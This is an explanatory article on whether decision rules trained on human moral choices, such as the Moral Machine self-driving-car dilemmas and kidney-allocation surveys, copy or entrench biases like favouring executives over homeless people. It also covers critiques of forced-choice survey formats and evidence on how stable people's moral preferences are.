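# Whether AI decision rules trained on human preferences entrench existing social discrimination

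## How human choices become a machine's decision rule

Software now helps make decisions that favour one person over another in fields such as hiring, finance, healthcare and driving. Every such system contains a decision rule, a procedure that picks one of the available options. Engineers or regulators can write that rule themselves, or they can collect many human choices and have a program work out a rule that fits them. The second approach is attractive where nobody agrees on the right answer, but people discriminate. If the people who supplied the choices favour the young, the fit or the well-off, the rule may do the same in every case it handles. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from hypothetical car crashes, the allocation of donor kidneys, and language models, the programs behind chatbots.

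### From the trolley to the car

The car-crash research takes its format from moral philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) described the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its path. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man. In a companion case, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This also exchanges one life for five, yet most people find it appalling, and Foot wanted to explain why. She argued that the driver faces a conflict between negative duties (duties not to injure), so he should do the least injury possible. The judge, however, would have to injure someone to bring aid, and the duty to bring aid is usually weaker than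 the duty not to injure.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody but lets five people die, so Foot's account seems to imply that the bystander should not throw the switch. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it anyway, but that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. She called the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not "the trolley problem".

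In Thomson's trolley cases, the people on the tracks are nobody in particular. Thomson suggests that the five might be disguised Mafia members who tied the sixth man down, but only as an example of a fact that could change a judgement about otherwise equal cases. Later research on machines made the victims' identity one of the main variables. In that research, a trolley-style dilemma is a hypothetical choice in which someone must be harmed and the respondent decides who.

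Self-driving cars gave engineers a reason to care about how a machine should choose whom to harm in an unavoidable crash. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) conceded that such crashes are unlikely. But they argued that with millions of cars on the road, even unlikely crashes will happen, and that programmers have to include some instruction for them whether or not they ever occur. Their six online surveys of US residents mostly varied how many people would die and whether the victims were inside the car. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, although participants in later surveys were reluctant to buy such a car. The researchers raised whether cars should take people's ages into account only as a question for the future. An overlapping team used an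 online game, the Moral Machine, to ask millions of people about age, as well as gender, fitness and social status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Machine experiment* that a car's software must also divide up risk in everyday driving, when harm is only possible. A car that gives a cyclist less room to stay clear of a truck has moved some risk from its passenger to the cyclist. People's answers about deaths that are certain may not carry over to such small risks, but both cases require deciding how much each person's safety counts.

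### Why anyone would ask the public

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue for pooling, which means combining many people's preferences into one rule. They reason that philosophers have not settled on ethical principles after centuries of argument, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best substitute. They also cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that pooling could produce better judgements than any one person's, because individual moral mistakes cancel out. Pooling can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not prejudices that most respondents share, which are the ones that matter for discrimination.

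Public acceptance also matters. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be "useless" if citizens rejected it and stayed away from self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a rule that frightens off buyers could delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevents in rare dilemmas. Some researchers also advocate, on democratic grounds, what *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes as participatory machine learning, a family of methods that bring the views of many stakeholders into a system's decisions.

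Few of these people want the public to have the final say. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences need not be "the primary arbiter" of policy. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, in Behavioral Scientist, proposes only to add large online surveys to opinion polls and public comment periods as ways to find out what people think.

A description of what people prefer does not by itself show what a machine should do. Suppose a survey finds that most respondents would save an executive rather than a homeless person. Concluding that a car should do the same requires a further premise, such as that machines ought to follow the majority, and survey data cannot supply that premise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces this point to David Hume and applies it to every method that trains on human choices. One reply is to assume a moral framework at the start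 and use the data only to fill in its details, such as how much weight each extra life should get. The paper argues that this only moves the gap, because the moral conclusions then depend on a framework that did not come from the data.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) adds an objection specific to trolley problems. Philosophers design these dilemmas to have no clear solution, so that they can make intuitions diverge and ask what explains the difference. Anyone who grades a machine by its agreement with the most popular answer is using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A sceptic could respond that there are no moral facts, so popular acceptance is the best target available. LaCroix grants this but objects that researchers still tend to present the result as ethics. That objection seems right against anyone who calls a car ethical because it matches a survey, but it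 is much weaker against someone who only wants to know what the public will tolerate. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* makes a similar distinction. It argues that surveys help to establish what is acceptable, while establishing what is permissible requires people to adjust intuitions, political norms and ethical positions to one another.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov of the research group MINT are more pessimistic. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that when people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing gives neither enough evidence that an answer is right nor the political legitimacy to impose it.

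### Learned and specified rules, personal and structural features

A specified rule is written down by people. For cars, the standard example comes from Germany, where a national ethics commission in 2017 ranked human life above animal life and ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. A learned rule is derived from data. Proposals tend to combine the two. Noothigattu and colleagues would apply their learned rule only after every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and if the law does not settle the matter. They also discuss a kidney-matching system from Freedman and colleagues, in which the written part of the rule maximises the number of matched patients and weights learned from survey answers only break ties. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022)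 lists assisting judges as another possible use.

The other distinction concerns what a rule takes into account. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, separate personal features, such as age, gender, fitness or social status, from structural features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk or whether the car must swerve. A rule that considers only the number of people at risk protects a banker and a beggar equally. But a rule that puts passengers before pedestrians, which is also structural, could favour people who can afford the car, even though wealth is not one of its criteria.

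### The stages from choice to rule

The system of Noothigattu and colleagues collects comparisons between outcomes, learns a model of each respondent, combines the models into one, and applies a voting rule when a dilemma arises. Bias can enter at any of these four steps, and at two others that a full account must include: the earlier choice of which features to ask about and the later updates that developers usually make to a system in use.

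The first step is to choose the features that describe each outcome, which in the car system include the number of victims and their age, gender and health. Bigman and Gray note that the Moral Machine's list included social status but left out race, religion and disability. A rule can discriminate openly by any listed feature, and it may still discriminate by an omitted one through a proxy, a listed feature that carries information about the omitted one.

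The next step is to ask people questions, which can introduce bias if the format or the circumstances draw out a leaning that respondents would not otherwise express. Most of this research uses forced-choice questions, which offer only two outcomes and no option to treat people equally. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 18.3 million such comparisons from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each. Across the seven studies in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, answers shifted with how much time people had and whether they took the passenger's or the pedestrian's point of view.

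Researchers turn people's answers into a decision rule by fitting a preference model, a formula that gives preferred options higher scores. A simple version gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. When a respondent keeps choosing to save the younger group, the fitting procedure raises the weight on youth until the scores match the choices reasonably well. The model can then score dilemmas that nobody has judged. This is useful, but it can also introduce bias, because the formula may extend a leaning to combinations of people that no respondent considered.

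Noothigattu and colleagues pool the individual models by merging them into a single summary. Another approach, virtual democracy, keeps the models separate and lets them vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules on the Moral Machine data, with one model per country as the voters, and warns that the results do not justify real-world use. With either approach, a majority's prejudice can override the objections of the people it hurts, and the preferences of anyone who never took part are not counted.

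The rule compares the available options and picks the one with the highest score, so even a slight bias in the scores can decide every similar case the same way. Developers may later retrain the system on newer choices. If the rule's past decisions have influenced those choices, the system will relearn some of its own bias.

Language models acquire a decision rule less visibly. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then usually apply preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that human or AI raters prefer. A user can ask the model whom to save even if nobody has drawn up a list of features or written a rule about executives and homeless people. *Justice After Identity* (2026) observes that the preferences such a system satisfies can be prejudiced or uninformed.

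### Copying, amplifying and entrenching

The charge that learned rules entrench discrimination runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A rule copies a bias when it reproduces that bias at its existing strength. To show this, a researcher has to give people and the rule the same dilemmas and find the same leaning at about the same size. Finding that a rule favours high-status people is not enough, because the leaning might have come from the designers rather than the respondents. The leaning also may not be social discrimination. Someone who saves a child before a pensioner may be thinking of the years each has left to live, with no contempt for the old, but saving an executive first is harder to explain charitably.

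To show that a decision rule amplifies human bias, a study has to measure the bias in people and in the rule on the same scale. Suppose 60% of respondents would have a self-driving car save an executive over a homeless person. A rule that saves the executive in 60 out of 100 such cases copies that bias. A rule that saves the executive in all 100 amplifies it, even though every decision matches the majority's choice. The result also depends on which human preference is used as the baseline. If most of those respondents would rather have the car ignore status, even the rule that saves the executive 60 times is more biased than the policy they want.

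Entrenching means making a bias last longer than it otherwise would. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires following the bias over time and comparing its course with what would have happened without the rule. A car that still applied the preferences of 2018 long after the public had abandoned them would be a good candidate, provided that human decision-makers would have changed in the meantime. They might not have, since officials can hold a prejudice for a whole career. Because engineers can replace software, a learned rule could in principle make a bias end sooner. It could also weaken a bias and then preserve the weaker version for decades.

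## What people chose in the Moral Machine dilemmas

Researchers need to know how strong a human bias is before they can tell whether a rule copies it. For car crashes, the largest measurement comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues opened to the public in June 2016. The published results use the 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017. The total eventually passed 100 million, according to *Moral Machine (2018-2020)* on Rahwan.me, the website of project leader Iyad Rahwan.

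### How the game built its dilemmas

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The player sees two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and each outcome kills a different group of one to five characters. The player is asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and answers by clicking on a picture. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy riding in the car.

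The dilemmas use 20 characters, including a man and a woman, an elderly man and woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller and a pregnant woman. The others are large people, athletes, executives and doctors of both sexes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six features, with two dilemmas each for species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining dilemma mixes characters at random. The game also varies three other features: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The nine features give about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

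Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the software matches the two groups closely for most features. A gender dilemma uses pairs such as a female doctor and a male doctor, with all the women on one side and all the men on the other. Age pairs keep gender constant and can match a boy with a man, or either with an elderly man, so "the young" in the results are sometimes adults. Fitness pairs follow the same pattern with large people, ordinary adults and athletes. To test numbers, the software creates two identical groups and adds characters to one.

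Status dilemmas are harder to interpret. The software sorts characters into three levels of "social value", with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and pregnant women, executives and doctors at the top. Saving a pregnant woman before a criminal reveals little about attitudes to class, so the published status result compares only executives with homeless people. (Including the other characters gave a similar effect.) This comparison is clearer, but it covers only the two ends of the social scale and doesn't show whether respondents would save a lawyer before a cleaner.

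### Reading the effect sizes

Awad and colleagues summarise each preference with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one feature changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other features. For age, the calculation takes every combination c of the other features, such as "passengers, car swerves", and compares young and old groups within it:

AMCE(age) = sum over c of weight(c) × [P(spared | young, c) − P(spared | old, c)]

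The weights correct for the game showing some combinations more often than others. Because the software assigned features at random, a difference that remains after this averaging is an effect of age itself on people's choices and not, for example, of young characters crossing legally more often.

The AMCE for age is 0.49, which means that respondents spared the younger group in roughly 74 to 75% of dilemmas between a younger and an older group, and the older group in about 25%. Respondents had to spare exactly one group, so if they spared the younger group in a share p of cases, they spared the older group in 1 − p. The AMCE is the difference between these shares, 2p − 1, so an AMCE of 0.49 gives p = 0.745.

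The size of the measured effects depends on which dilemmas are included. The researchers later added some in which both groups were of the same type, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They estimate that including these dilemmas and giving them equal weight would have halved the effects for age, gender, fitness, status and species, without any change in people's attitudes. A machine's choices can be compared with these figures only if it faced the same kind of dilemma.

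The average also doesn't show how respondents divide. An AMCE of 0.49 could mean that about three-quarters of respondents always save the young and the rest always save the old, or that everyone saves the young about three times out of four.

### Which people respondents favoured

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing people who cross legally came next, followed by those for sparing people of higher status, the fit, and women. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course (AMCE 0.06).

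Awad and colleagues plot the worldwide effects for status, fitness and gender without giving the numbers, but their country plots show roughly how large the effects are. The table shows approximate ranges across 130 countries, with each AMCE converted into a share of dilemmas as in the age example.

| Group favoured | AMCE across countries | Share of dilemmas in which respondents spared that group |
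|---|---|---|
| More characters over fewer | 0.40 to 0.60 | 70 to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.40 to 0.60 | 70 to 80% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73% |
| Executives over homeless people | 0.20 to 0.50 | 60 to 75% |
| Fit over large people | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.30 | 50 to 65% |

The status effect is large. In the countries where it was strongest, being an executive rather than homeless mattered about as much as being young did in the average country. The fitness and gender effects are much smaller, and in a few countries respondents hardly distinguished between men and women.

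The researchers also ranked individual characters by how much more or less likely they were to be spared than an ordinary adult. They used the fully random dilemmas in which a character stood alone on one side. The baby in the stroller ranked first, followed by the girl, the boy, the pregnant woman and then doctors, who ranked ahead of athletes and executives. Below them, in descending order, were the large woman, the large man, the homeless person, the elderly man, the elderly woman, the dog, the criminal and the cat. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an ordinary adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower.

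Parts of this ranking are defensible. Respondents may have favored children because they have more years left to live, and doctors over executives because doctors save lives. It is harder to justify ranking a large man below an athlete, or a homeless person below nearly every other adult. Respondents' motives cannot be determined from the ranking alone, because they were not asked to explain their choices.

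These preferences were shared across demographic groups. About 490,000 players completed an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. When the researchers compared contrasting groups on each characteristic, no group reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. Respondents earning less than $10,000 a year favoured sparing executives over homeless people, as did those earning more than $80,000. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, also compared Western and Eastern countries and again found no reversals. Because no group reversed the preference for higher-status people, pooling the groups' responses cannot cancel it out.

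### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine AMCEs, rescaled so that every feature counted equally. A clustering program started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The resulting tree had three clusters at the top.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with a history of French influence. Preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had unusually strong preferences for women and fit people, and favoured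 humans over pets less than respondents elsewhere did.

The clusters loosely resemble an existing map of world cultures. When the researchers cut their tree into nine clusters and paired each with a different cultural group from that map, about 54% of countries fell into matching groups, far more than random groupings achieved.

On average, people in all 117 countries favoured the young and people of higher status, but the strength of these preferences varied. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use a version of the data in which 0 marks the country with the weakest preference and 1 the country with the strongest, so even a country that scores 0 favoured these groups. On status, Mexico scores 0.63, the United States 0.52, China 0.43 and Japan 0.37. The gaps on age are wider, from 0.68 for Mexico to 0.10 for China. A carmaker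 that tuned its software to each country's preferences would change how strongly its cars favoured executives over homeless people, but the cars would still favour executives in every country.

### Inequality and the treatment of women

If respondents' choices reflect their societies, the choices should vary with how those societies treat people. Awad and colleagues tested this with Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that ranges from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

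Countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Across 98 countries, the correlation between the status effect and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, was 0.41. The status effect also had a correlation of −0.3 with the rule of law, so countries with stronger legal institutions tended to distinguish less between executives and homeless people.

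Respondents in nearly all countries preferred to spare women, but this preference was stronger where women had better prospects for health and survival, with a correlation of 0.29 across 104 countries. The researchers measured these prospects with an index that combines women's life expectancy relative to men's with the ratio of girls to boys at birth. A low share of girls can be a sign of infanticide or sex-selective abortion.

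A small AMCE for gender does not necessarily indicate fairness. Respondents in a country may spare men and women almost equally because they believe in equal treatment, or because they place a low value on women's lives, which cancels out the preference for sparing women found elsewhere. In both cases, a rule fitted to their answers would appear to treat men and women equally.

Both correlations fit the idea that people bring prevailing norms into the game, and that a rule trained on their answers would therefore reflect those norms. But the correlations are moderate. When squared, they imply that one ranking accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other for inequality and status, and 8% for the gender measures. The experiment also did not include a decision rule to compare with the players.

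Awad and colleagues offer two explanations for the status result. Regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or a country's egalitarian norms may affect both how much inequality it tolerates and how its people play the game. Reducing inequality should eventually weaken the preference for executives if the first explanation is right, but it might not if the second is, because the norms would be causing both the inequality and the preference.

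In their supplement, Awad and colleagues raise a third possible explanation, that high-status people are over-represented among the players, especially in unequal countries. They point to a "moral hazard" in which driverless cars would protect their wealthy owners at other people's expense. If so, a rule trained on the data would reproduce the views of a well-off minority rather than those of the whole society. Low earners shared the preference for executives, which is some evidence against this explanation, although many low earners on such a site could be students who expect to earn more later.

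Comparisons between countries cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because the researchers randomised the characters' features but not the countries' levels of inequality. They report that the results held when they controlled for several other national characteristics, but say they do not aim to identify the causes. Neighbouring countries also share history, religion and language, so the data from 98 countries amount to fewer than 98 independent observations. Dezeen's *MIT surveys two million people to set out ethical framework* reported that the southern countries tended to have both more inequality and a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. Something else these countries share could explain part of the correlation.

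### How far the results can be trusted

People chose to visit the Moral Machine site, so they were not a representative sample. Those who completed the survey were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. The worldwide averages give more weight to countries with many players, such as the United States and Russia, and some countries in the comparison have little more than 100 respondents.

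To test whether their unrepresentative sample affected the results, the researchers reweighted their American respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the already weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one country and assumes that people who played resemble people who did not but match them on those four traits. Representative samples would probably still show a preference for saving more lives, but the small effects for fitness and gender might change in some countries.

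The measurements seem reliable. The effects had the same direction whether players used a phone or a computer and whether a dilemma came early or late in the session. Preferences were stronger among players who clicked a button to read a description of the characters. Players who relied on the pictures may not have recognized some characters, so the published effects may be too small.

A more serious limitation is that players knew for certain who would die and who each character was, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is technologically unrealistic. A real car would have to estimate both. It could not directly detect that a pedestrian is an executive and would have to guess from something like clothing, so a rule that favoured executives would in practice favour people who look like them. How the public would feel about that is unknown because the game did not test this.

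Because the game left out race and disability, nobody can use its data to fit an explicit preference about either, which is surely a good thing. But the game also didn't test whether respondents would discriminate by race, so the lack of a measured racial bias is no evidence that they have none. A fourth limitation, that players could not ask for equal treatment, has prompted enough research to need separate discussion.

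The answers also date from before self-driving cars were common. In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues warn that preferences may change once such cars start killing real, identifiable people. They present their results as a baseline for measuring any change.

### What the researchers recommended

Awad and colleagues did not ask policymakers to put these preferences into law. "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others," they write in a footnote to the supplement, adding that they do not suggest cars should discriminate by any of the game's categories. In the paper, they say governments need not let cars favour children, women, athletes or executives just because the public does. They also say the data should not be the final word on what societies want, and in the accepted manuscript they hope governments will organise inclusive public consultations.

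"The Moral Machine Experiment" is less neutral about age. It lists sparing the young, along with sparing humans and sparing more lives, as a possible building block for universal machine ethics, even though the German rules forbid distinctions by age. According to the paper, a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain why and prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. This is a prediction about public reaction, not an argument that children's lives are worth more. Still, the paper ends with the hope that machines will "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community chooses, and it leaves open which preferences should qualify. Co-author Jean-François Bonnefon told Dezeen that the results would be "very important to align artificial intelligence to human values".

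*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model's nine AMCEs as a point in nine-dimensional space and counts a shorter distance from the human point as better alignment. A model that ignores social status therefore scores lower, because a perfect score requires favouring executives over homeless people as strongly as the players did. Ng and Kasneci also use the data as a benchmark, but only as a description of what people prefer. They caution that the answers may reflect existing power structures within countries rather than informed consensus.

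## Whether forced choices show what people want from machines

Players of the Moral Machine could not tell the car to ignore who its victims were. Bigman and Gray suspected that many would have done so if given the option, and that the game therefore made people look more in favor of discrimination than they are. They ran three studies to test this.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

For the first study, in April 2019, the researchers recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples meant to match each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. They asked eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's features except species, instead of showing pictures of a crash. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, faced a forced choice, such as killing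 elderly people to save children or the reverse. The rest could also answer that cars should treat both groups' lives equally.

When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, so the two groups should have held similar views. If they did, at least 85% of participants would save women when forced to choose and yet want cars to ignore gender. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports from the study's supplement that 96.1% saved children over elderly people when forced to choose. When equal treatment was also offered, 77.3% chose it and only 22.2% saved the children.

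The 87.7% is also far higher than the Moral Machine's own result for gender, an AMCE of 0.12, which means that players spared women in about 56% of dilemmas. Bigman and Gray's questions mentioned only one feature at a time, so a participant with a faint inclination to save women had no other basis for choosing. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the answers whether participants believed gender should matter or only used it to break a tie.

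The equal-treatment option did not mention killing, so some participants may have picked it because it sounded as if nobody would die. In the second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

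In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only structural features to make decisions, and the other also used personal features. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. But this was also a forced choice, and it grouped the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to favor children but was appalled at the idea of favoring executives had to accept both preferences or reject both. The result is strong evidence that people reject a car with all of these preferences, but much weaker evidence about any single preference.

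### The reply and the sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that players had no explicit way to ask for equality, but argued that they had an implicit one. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so a player who thought cars should ignore age could decide by another feature, for instance by always letting the car stay on course. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have vanished. The arithmetic is correct, but players would have had to invent the strategy themselves and stick to it. Few seem to have always kept the car on course, since the overall preference for doing so was only 0.06.

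They also objected to the wording, because the equality option in the first study could just as accurately be described as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people, which fewer people would choose. Under the second study's blunter wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. The two studies recruited different people, which may account for some of the drop.

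Answers to the question about numbers suggest that wording mattered. In the first study, 39.7% of participants said that cars should treat a larger and a smaller group equally, but only 17.9% did in the second. Many of the 39.7% probably meant that every life has the same value, not that a car should ignore how many people it kills.

The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with nine sliders, one per feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player who wanted equal treatment could set it to the middle. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own choices, so moving it meant correcting the estimate. More than 99% of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers settings from 585,531 people.

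The slider settings matched the dilemma results on age, clearly favouring the young, and the most common setting was not the midpoint. The same was true of sparing humans, larger groups and people who cross legally. For gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The two measures clearly differed only on status. Players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas with an AMCE of 0.35, about as strongly as they favoured legal crossers, but the most common slider setting was equal treatment.

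Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people like to stay consistent with what they have just done. This may have inflated the agreement on age, because the sliders started from players' earlier choices. Consistency cannot explain the gap on status, because it would have led players to favour executives. A wish to look fair could explain that gap, if players held a preference they were embarrassed to state. But people who are embarrassed to state a preference are unlikely to want a car to act on it.

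### What a car does when it ignores personal features

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that what participants in earlier studies wanted is better called "impartiality" than "equality". They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if certain facts about the people involved have no influence on it. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing but doesn't supply others, so a car that ignores gender still needs a rule for cases where it must hit someone. It could choose at random, alternate between male and female victims, or stay on course whoever is in front.

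They put these three rules to 102 people, in dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. The options were worded bluntly, for example that the alternating car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person. Participants chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age. The most popular impartial rule was to stay on course (76.1%), ahead of random choice (67.0%) and alternation (61.1%).

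The sample was small, and Bigman worked on both this study and the original ones. Still, this was a harder test, and large majorities again wanted cars to ignore gender and status. Support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 61% to 41% across three versions of the question. The researchers suggest that how the impartial option was framed may explain the difference, and they warn against comparing the figures too closely.

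Other surveys suggest that people like being able to avoid choosing between victims. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), reports that participants preferred randomised outcomes, both in hypothetical cases and when they had something at stake. The 330 respondents in *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* rated random decisions as the most just, although slightly more of them said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome. The Moral Machine did not offer that option because the car's brakes had failed in its scenarios.

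### What this means for a rule trained on choices

Bigman and Gray can conclude that most people do not want cars to use gender, fitness or status to decide whom to spare, and that a forced choice is a poor way to find this out. Their findings do not show that the format created the leanings from nothing, because people who want equality still lean one way when forced to choose, and on status they lean the same way in every country that the Moral Machine compared. Awad and colleagues can conclude that many people favour the young even when free to ask for equality, but they cannot say the same of high status and do not try to. They write that players' choices may well show an implicit bias against lower-status victims, and that players would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

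A preference model fitted to the dilemmas will reproduce that bias, and ordinary checks won't reveal it. Developers often judge such a model by how well it predicts choices held back from training. A model that gives executives extra weight will predict those choices better than one that ignores status, so it will pass. More data of the same kind will only make the estimate of that weight more precise. The resulting rule would match players' choices but still discriminate where they most often asked for equal treatment when using the sliders.

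For gender and status, people's stated principles look like a better guide than their forced choices. A carmaker needs a policy for all crashes, rather than a prediction of what a person would do in one. The policy questions and sliders addressed this directly, and respondents have favoured equality under each wording. There is still a case for trusting the forced choices, because people say admirable things in surveys, and a choice between two particular victims may be closer to what they would accept in practice. For age, there may be no settled principle to follow. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that the two methods draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences".

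### Whether people repeat their own choices

Training on choices also assumes that people would choose the same way next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with hypothetical kidney patients. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

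The researchers measured stability on each repeated pair:

stability = times the participant chose their more frequent pick ÷ times they saw the pair

Stability is the share of times a participant gives their more frequent answer to a repeated question. It runs from 50%, for someone split evenly between the two patients, to 100%. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, average stability was above 99% on three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% on three controversial pairs. Only five participants never changed an answer. Even at 86% stability, if a person chooses independently each time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

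Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. They had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual pick. Answers were least stable when a participant's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for anyone training a model, because close calls give the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

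Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, not much more than models of two different people (73.4%), though the models of different people were fitted to more data. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per session. Even models of simulated participants who always followed one rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

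*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. It analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions and changed 6 to 20% of their answers on average. Models trained on individuals had error rates 11 to 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for steadier participants. Some people relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. Their choices alone cannot show which, so a developer who trusts the latest answers could be training a model on choices people made because they were tired.

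Both studies used kidney patients, and results might differ for car crashes. But Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work on trolley-style dilemmas in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgement about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

Random reversals make a bias look smaller than it is. If people flip a fraction e of their choices at random, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − 2e). With e = 0.1, the Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.35 for status would reflect a true effect of about 0.44. Unstable choices are therefore no reason to dismiss the preference for executives as noise. Systematic shifts are more worrying, because a model could learn them as if they were values. For example, if tired respondents choose by whichever feature is most striking, the model will give that feature too much weight.

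### Dilemmas as tests of machines

Some critics object to the dilemmas whatever options they include. LaCroix argues that the dilemmas have no correct answers to grade a machine against. LaCroix also worries that once a field adopts agreement with survey answers as its standard, a company could call a car ethical for matching the average respondent, and researchers would find it harder to see what is wrong with that.

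Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, complain that the game covers too narrow a range of cases, all chosen in a way that makes saving the most lives look right. In one case they suggest, a car will hit a vehicle whose passenger wears no seatbelt unless it swerves into a vehicle whose passenger does. Swerving would probably save a life, since the belted passenger is more likely to survive, but it would punish the careful person. They think programmers should consider who is spared and whether a car's programming encourages recklessness.

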